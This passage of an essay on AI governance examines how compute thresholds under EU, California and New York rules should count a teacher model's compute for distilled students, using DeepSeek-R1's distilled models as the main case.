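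Generating the data takes more compute relative to pretraining when the base model is small. If Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were a systemic-risk model, generating the data would take about 1.6% of the compute used to pretrain it, or 22% if the GPUs ran at their theoretical peak. Both figures are below the one-third threshold.

Including the compute used to train the teacher would raise the 32B student's total to about 100%, three times the threshold. Whether the student exceeds the threshold therefore depends on the exclusion of parent models, not on the rule about private and public data.

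The 10²⁵ FLOP test for systemic risk uses the student's cumulative training compute, including the pretraining of its base model. That total is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding all the compute DeepSeek used to train the teacher would raise it to about 6.9 × 10²⁴, still under the threshold. So if the Commission counted teachers, DeepSeek would have become the student's provider, but the student would not have become a systemic-risk model.

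Becoming the provider of an ordinary model would have done little for safety. As the European Commission explains, a modifier's documentation duties cover only the modification. Providers who release a model free of charge under a free and open licence are exempt from most of those duties and mainly have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties requires testing for dangerous capabilities. The one-third threshold was designed to determine who has these duties, so an assessor shouldn't treat it as a safe limit on fine-tuning.

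### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe the bill, it applied to "covered models", which took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, it would have produced a "derivative" of the original model.

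For a base model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations, this limit was 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's one third. It would have been a smaller share for larger base models. Fine-tuning apparently wouldn't have counted at all if the base wasn't already a covered model.

Pistillo and Villalobos think the bill's definition of a derivative could have included distilled models, because it mentioned copies of a covered model with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning". That reading seems implausible for student models like DeepSeek's, because they are modified copies of Qwen and Llama models and contain none of the teacher's weights.

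An earlier draft, from May 2024, also covered models trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. A strong student model might have met that description at a much lower compute figure, but legislators dropped the wording. In his veto message, Newsom questioned whether regulation should depend on cost and the number of computations or on a system's actual risks.

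In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. This closes the gap that Pistillo and Villalobos had found in the federal executive order, but the law has no rule for a teacher's compute. DeepSeek's 32B student is at about 3.5% of the threshold, and would be at about 7% with the teacher included.

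The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further by covering some distilled models. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, and also to models made from one of those by "knowledge distillation" if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. Its definition of distillation included supervised training on a larger model's outputs, which is how DeepSeek trained its student models.

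Even so, the act would not have come close to covering the 32B student. The teacher didn't qualify, because V3's pretraining took about a thirtieth of 10²⁶ operations and cost $5.3 million. The student's fine-tuning cost at most about $5,000, a thousandth of the floor. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The June text is therefore good evidence of how legislators tried to handle distillation, but not of what the law now requires.

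### Two proposals for counting the teacher

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, when neither the AI Act nor the US executive order addressed distillation. They worried that developers could get around a compute threshold in two ways. A developer could use distillation to improve a model below the threshold instead of training a larger one that would cross it. It could also train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a smaller student.

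They propose two remedies. One is to regulate a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, whatever the student's own compute. The other is to lower the threshold for distilled models by the factor by which distillation reduces compute, which they estimate at up to about ten. The US threshold would become 10²⁵ and the EU threshold 10²⁴.

The teacher rule would cover none of DeepSeek's six students, because R1's total training compute was about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at most, below the existing EU threshold of 10²⁵. The lower threshold would cover the three largest students if their bases' pretraining counts towards the total. Qwen2.5-14B took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the other two bases took more. The 7B and 8B students would fall just short.

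With a lower threshold, the outcome depends on the size of the base model and hardly at all on the amount of distillation. Under a literal reading of the proposal, the model that Hu and colleagues fine-tuned on only 920 solutions would be presumed to pose a systemic risk, but its base model would not.

The factor of ten is also uncertain. Among the examples Pistillo and Villalobos give, DistilBERT is only 40% smaller than its teacher, while MiniMA took 50 times less compute than its teacher. In a third set of results they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a saving of only 2.5 times. Epoch AI found with models distilled from R1 that the saving also depends on the subject, so any single factor will be too strict for some abilities and too loose for others.

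Enforcement is a bigger problem for the rule based on the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that detecting an unreleased teacher depends on how thoroughly regulators verify compute reports and whether they check models used only inside a company. Otherwise they expect the burden on regulators to be light, because at the end of 2024 fewer than 20 organisations had trained models above 10²⁵ FLOP and fewer than 40 above 10²⁴. But those models are mostly potential teachers, and the rule would apply to their students, which can be any size and can be made by almost anyone. In a footnote, Pistillo and Villalobos concede that the number of developers could grow a lot, since a team of six made Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

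A regulator would also have to establish which teacher a student learned from. Many people can handle a public dataset before a developer uses it, and the developer may not know which model wrote every answer. Some model-written text also gets into pretraining data by accident, as answers from OpenAI's models did with V3. If any amount counted, the rule could cover a large share of recent models. The rule would need a minimum amount, which the proposal doesn't include.

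Both remedies could burden people whose models are harmless. Pistillo and Villalobos defend their 15% threshold for fine-tuning partly by arguing that small developers could never reach it, because 15% of a 10²⁶-FLOP training run would cost more than $15 million. Distillation has no such cost barrier. Somebody who trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics tutor on a few thousand answers from a teacher above the threshold would have the same duties as the developer of a leading model. So would anyone who repeated the 2023 imitation experiments with such a teacher, even if the student learned little more than the teacher's style.

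A cost floor like New York's would protect these developers, but it would also exempt DeepSeek's 32B student and almost anything else made as cheaply. The European Commission can instead designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, however much compute went into it. But a developer has to notify the Commission only when its model meets the compute threshold, so the Commission would have to find a student below the threshold itself or rely on an alert from its scientific panel.

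## How should the teacher's compute be counted?

DeepSeek's 32B student has a compute ratio of 0.05–0.07% if only its own fine-tuning counts, and about 100% if all the training behind its teacher counts too. The low figure is roughly the compute needed to repeat the fine-tuning with the teacher's text already in hand, while the high figure is the compute needed when starting with only the base model. Both are valid measures of compute used, but an assessor wants to know how much a base model can gain, and it is better to measure that gain directly.

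### Four conventions

| Convention | Question it answers | Ratio for the 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| Count nothing for the teacher | How much compute changed the student's weights? | 0.05–0.07% |
| Count generation only | What does the student take if the teacher already exists? | 0.12–0.14% |
| Count a share of the teacher's training | What is this student's portion of everything spent? | About 17% if six students share the teacher, 0.2% if 1,000 do |
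| Count all of it | What does the student take if no teacher exists? | About 100% |

The usual practice is to leave out the teacher's compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with staff from Google DeepMind, explains that Epoch AI's own estimates include pretraining and post-training but not the generation of synthetic data. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, doesn't mention distillation. It recommends leaving out discarded versions of a model and reporting separately trained models separately. It also accepts any approximation that changes the total by less than 5%, so a developer could apparently leave out both the teacher's compute and the compute used to fine-tune a student like DeepSeek's.

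This convention has the advantage that the student's developer knows the figure. But the figure depends on how much text the student trained on, not on what the text contained, so it misleads when used to predict capability.

Counting generation gives a realistic budget for someone who has access to a teacher but no text from it. The EU's cumulative count includes generation when the data is private. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (Lambert and Luccioni, 2026) measures the electricity used in every stage of distillation from a 32-billion-parameter teacher on a single GPU, including generation. It compares fine-tuning on existing datasets with fine-tuning on the teacher's answers to the same prompts, and measures quality as the average fraction of the teacher's score that the student reached on five benchmarks.

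| Student's parameters | Energy, existing answers | Energy, teacher's answers | Quality, existing answers | Quality, teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.00 kWh | 16.65 kWh | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 7 billion | 19.50 kWh | 28.25 kWh | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 13 billion | 34.60 kWh | 40.70 kWh | 0.99 | 0.85 |

Using the teacher added 6 to 10 kWh, which more than doubled the total for the smallest student and raised it by less than a fifth for the largest. If ten of the smallest students shared the teacher's text, it would add only about 1 kWh to each. Sharing wouldn't justify using the teacher for the two larger students, because they also performed worse than those trained on existing answers.

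One of the three existing datasets in the comparison, OpenR1-Math-220k, consists of solutions written by a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. The table leaves out the energy used to write those solutions because another group had already generated them.

Generation compute is also a poor guide to how useful the text is. It rises with the teacher's active parameters, so a token from R1 takes more than four times as much compute as one from Qwen3-8B. Yet in the test by Yang and colleagues, a 7B student trained on Qwen3-8B's solutions did better than one trained on R1's.

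The third convention divides the teacher's training compute among its uses. None of the laws or guidance in the last section works this way, and one difficulty is deciding what counts as a use. DeepSeek trained six students on the same data, so an equal split would assign the 32B model about 17% of the teacher's training compute, just over the 15% line of Pistillo and Villalobos. Adding a seventh student would reduce that share to about 14%, below the line, even though the 32B model itself would be unchanged.

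Splitting the teacher's training compute by tokens generated gives a very different answer. Suppose the teacher generates 10 trillion tokens over its lifetime, most of them for ordinary users. The roughly 33 billion it generated for the students' dataset would be 0.33% of that total, so the dataset would be assigned 0.33% of the teacher's training compute. Nobody can know the lifetime total while the teacher is still in use, or at any point after its weights are made public.

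Counting all of the teacher's compute suits a company that is deciding whether to build a teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos come close to this approach by proposing to regulate any student whose teacher is above the threshold.

Counting everything that went into the teacher has no natural stopping point. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up only a minority of research and development compute at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, so including failed experiments could more than double the teacher's total. A teacher can also have been trained on another model's outputs. V3's pretraining data, for example, included answers from OpenAI's models.

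Outsiders also have to guess at much of the teacher's total compute. Epoch AI estimated that the RL behind R1-Zero took a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model, but the GPU hours DeepSeek reported suggest about 3%, even with a generous assumption about GPU speed. DeepSeek is unusually open, and most owners of closed teachers publish nothing that would allow such an estimate.

### Apple's cost formula

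Busbridge and colleagues, whose scaling law predicts a student's loss, also give a formula for what the student costs. With the usual approximation of two operations per parameter in a forward pass, it becomes

total compute = 6 N_S D_S + a × 2 N_T D_S + b × 6 N_T D_T

N_S and N_T are the student's and teacher's parameter counts, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they were trained on. The first term is the compute for training the student, the second is for calculating the teacher's probabilities on every token the student sees, and the third is for pretraining the teacher. a and b are each set to 1 to include their term or 0 to leave it out.

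Take a student with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens, and a teacher with 3 billion parameters that trained on 60 billion:

| Situation | a | b | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher exists and its probabilities are already on disk | 0 | 0 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| The teacher exists but still has to process the text | 1 | 0 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Someone trains the teacher and stores its probabilities for many students | 0 | 1 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
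| Someone trains the teacher for this student alone | 1 | 1 | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

The student's training is the same in every row, but the total varies by a factor of 11. In this kind of distillation, a teacher three times the student's size uses as much compute to process the text as the student uses to train on it.

For each of the four situations, Busbridge and colleagues used their scaling law to find the best student that a given amount of total compute could produce, and compared it with a student of the same size trained without a teacher. When the teacher's pretraining didn't count, distillation produced the better student at modest budgets. Ordinary training caught up once there was enough compute, and larger students needed more compute to reach that point. When the teacher's pretraining did count, ordinary training was at least as good at every budget.

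Distillation therefore saves compute only when the student's own compute is below a limit that depends on its size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. The limit exists because a teacher speeds up learning but doesn't change what a model of the student's size can represent. With unlimited data, distillation can at best reach the same loss as training without a teacher, and it does so only with the right teacher.

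If something similar holds for fine-tuning, a teacher helps most when the student's budget is small, which is also when the compute ratio looks most reassuring. But the second condition may not apply to DeepSeek's students. Apple's students learned to predict web text, for which real web text is a strong alternative to a teacher. For competition mathematics, DeepSeek's alternative was RL on the same base, which performed much worse than distillation.

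The choice of convention also affects which teacher is worth building. When Busbridge and colleagues counted only the compute used to run the teacher on the student's text, the best teacher was a small model trained for as long as possible. It was trained on 10¹⁷ tokens, the most they allowed and far more text than anyone has. When they counted only the teacher's pretraining, the best teacher was the model that reached the required loss with the least training compute. A rule that counts generation but not the teacher's training, such as the EU's cumulative count, gives developers a reason to shift compute into training the teacher.

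### One student with three histories

Three developers could fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B on the same 800,000 samples, in the same order and with the same settings. They would end up with the same weights, even if the text was produced differently in each case.

The first developer had to train the teacher. The second downloaded text from an already public teacher that 1,000 student models have used so far. The third had people write every sample by hand, and their text was word for word what the teacher would have written.

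| Where the text came from | Count nothing | Count generation | Count a share | Count all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher trained for this student alone | 0.05–0.07% | 0.12–0.14% | About 100% | About 100% |
| A public teacher with 1,000 students | 0.05–0.07% | 0.12–0.14% | About 0.2% | About 100% |
| People | 0.05–0.07% | 0.05–0.07% | 0.05–0.07% | 0.05–0.07% |

The first two rows differ in how much compute a newcomer needs. Before DeepSeek released R1, someone who wanted its reasoning traces would have had to build a comparable model. Afterwards, they needed only enough hardware to run R1, or a copy of somebody else's dataset. The compute a newcomer needed to make such a student therefore fell by a factor of several hundred on the day of the release, and counting all of the teacher's compute hides that drop.

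Counting the teacher's full training compute for every student also overstates the total. If 1,000 students are each assigned the full 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, their totals include 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP of teacher training, 1,000 times the amount actually used. Dividing the teacher's compute among the students gives the correct total, but each student's ratio then keeps falling as other people train more students.

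The handwritten dataset has no teacher compute to count, so its ratio is tiny under every convention, but writing it would take an enormous amount of work. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 4.31 billion tokens is about 3.2 billion words. Someone who wrote 1,000 words an hour, which is fast for competition mathematics, would need 3.2 million hours, or about 1,600 working years. At $50 an hour, that would cost $160 million, compared with $10,000 for DeepSeek's dataset and $5.3 million for V3's entire pretraining. Even the fullest FLOP count would leave out this labour.

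The three students are identical, yet their ratios range from 0.05% to 100%. A number that predicts what a model can do has to be the same for identical models. Only the first convention gives all three the same ratio, because it does not depend on where the text came from.

### Teachers inside the base

So far the teacher's compute has affected only the numerator. The denominator, the base model's pretraining compute, often leaves out a teacher's compute too.

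Microsoft's phi-4, which gained 25 points on AIME 2024 from 1,000 of R1's solutions, is one example. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4o generated much of phi-4's training data, using about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pretraining. Adding that to the pretraining compute would lower the ratio of any later fine-tuning compute to pretraining compute by about a fifth. Adding GPT-4o's own training compute would probably lower it much further, but OpenAI hasn't published that figure. Epoch AI describes phi-4 as a relatively extreme case because so much of its data was synthetic.

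Leaving out the teacher's compute can make a large difference. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% of the compute to train, so training BERT took about 33 times as much compute as training DistilBERT. A fine-tune that used 1% of DistilBERT's training compute would be only 0.03% of the total with BERT included.

Newer bases have the same problem, usually without published figures. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. The Qwen2.5 report mentions that two 72-billion-parameter models from the previous generation wrote some of the pretraining data, but it doesn't give the amount. If it was a tenth of the 18 trillion tokens, writing it took

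2 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP

or about 7% of the pretraining compute of Qwen2.5-32B. That would be roughly 100 times as much as the teacher used to write the data for DeepSeek's students.

Anyone who adds a teacher's compute to the numerator should also add the compute of the base model's own teachers to the denominator, for consistency. This wouldn't make the ratio a better predictor. The 15% line is based on how loss falls as models train on ordinary text, and a base model pretrained on a teacher's text may be more capable than its compute suggests. Some of phi-4's gain from R1's solutions may be due to what it had already learned from GPT-4o, and no version of the ratio can separate the two teachers' effects.

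### Measuring the gain in compute

The four conventions add up the compute that went into a student. Another approach is to start from the student's score and estimate how much compute it would have taken to reach that score by other means.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) call one such measure the compute-equivalent gain. It is the ratio C′/C, where C is the improved model's actual training compute and C′ is the estimated pretraining compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised the score as much as using five times the pretraining compute would have.

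One case Davidson and colleagues consider is Orca, the 13-billion-parameter student of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Pretraining took about 8 × 10²² FLOP, and fine-tuning took about 2 × 10²¹, roughly 2.5% as much. Orca approximately matched ChatGPT on a range of tests, and they guess that ChatGPT's training took between 4 and 24 times as much compute as Orca's. Taking the middle of that range, they estimate a compute-equivalent gain of about 10.

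A gain of 10 is equivalent to adding 900% to a model's compute, and neither extreme convention gives a figure close to that. Orca's fine-tuning added 2.5% to its compute if the teacher is left out. Counting all of GPT-4's training, which took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would add 25,000%.

The same method works for DeepSeek's students. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 23.3% on AIME 2024, and DeepSeek's 7B student scored 55.5%. Both bases saw 18 trillion tokens, so their pretraining compute differs only by their size:

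compute-equivalent gain > 72/7 ≈ 10

The 1.5B student also beat the 72B model, scoring 28.9%, which would put the gain above 48. But its lead was less than two problems out of 30, so the bound of 10 is safer. Even that bound is rough, because both small students started from base models with extra mathematics training and the 72B model had a tighter limit on answer length.

A large gain can also mean that pretraining is a bad way to improve a particular score. Without long reasoning, models improve slowly on AIME as they get larger, so almost anything that teaches long reasoning will look equivalent to an enormous amount of pretraining. Davidson and colleagues had this problem with Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on scientific text. Using a fitted trend, they estimated a gain of 1.2 million on the MATH benchmark when the model could also vote among many answers, and 12 on the science and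 mathematics questions of a broader test. They consider some of these estimates implausibly high. A gain measured for one model on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the gain for another base model or skill.

Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023) uses a similar idea, adjusted compute, for models that reuse older ones. This is the compute that training from scratch would need to reach the same performance. For a new model that learns from an older teacher, the article assumes

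adjusted compute = the model's own compute + α × the teacher's adjusted compute

where α is the fraction of the teacher's compute that carries over, between 0 and 1. The article was about companies that train a much larger model every year. With budgets growing 4.2 times a year, even perfect reuse would make adjusted compute only 4.2/(4.2 − 1) ≈ 1.3 times the real figure, because last year's model is so small by comparison.

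A small student with a large teacher is in the opposite position. For DeepSeek's 7B student, with α at its maximum of 1 and the teacher's adjusted compute set equal to its real compute, the formula gives

(7.6 × 10²³ + 3.4 × 10²⁴) / (7.6 × 10²³) ≈ 5.5

This is only about half of the lower bound calculated from AIME scores. RL is a likely reason, because it raised the teacher's mathematics score far above what the same compute would have achieved in pretraining. The teacher's FLOP count therefore understates how much it could pass on. On a test of general knowledge, the formula could easily overestimate instead. The article assumes values of α rather than measuring them, and the right value probably differs between skills.

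### Doing without the teacher

A more practical measure is replacement compute, the compute needed to train the same base model to the same score without a teacher, by whatever method works best. In the Qwen team's comparison, RL took about ten times as many GPU hours as on-policy distillation and still finished with a lower score, so the replacement compute for that distillation is more than ten times its student-side compute.

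The RL run never reached the distilled model's score, so we don't know how much more compute RL would need to match it. DeepSeek's RL run on Qwen2.5-32B also stopped well short of the distilled model, so it leaves the same question open. For a task like parity, which a model can't learn from final answers alone, RL could need practically infinite compute to replace the teacher. The compute needed also falls whenever someone finds a better RL method, and measuring it properly requires the compute-heavy training that distillation was meant to avoid.

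An assessor can avoid these conversions by distilling the base model and testing the distilled model. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues recommend that evaluators apply the best available enhancements before testing a model for dangerous capabilities, and treat the test result as a lower bound. They also suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the dangerous capability level.

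The strongest teacher is often not the best one, so it is necessary to try several. For a base model of this size, that wouldn't be expensive. If each attempt cost as much as DeepSeek's dataset and fine-tuning, trying ten teachers would cost around $150,000, or 3% of the cost of V3's pretraining.

Assessment is harder for dangerous skills because the assessor needs a teacher that has the skill and will demonstrate it, and because the resulting dataset is itself hazardous. The assessment's result also goes out of date, as it would have within six months for Qwen2.5-32B.
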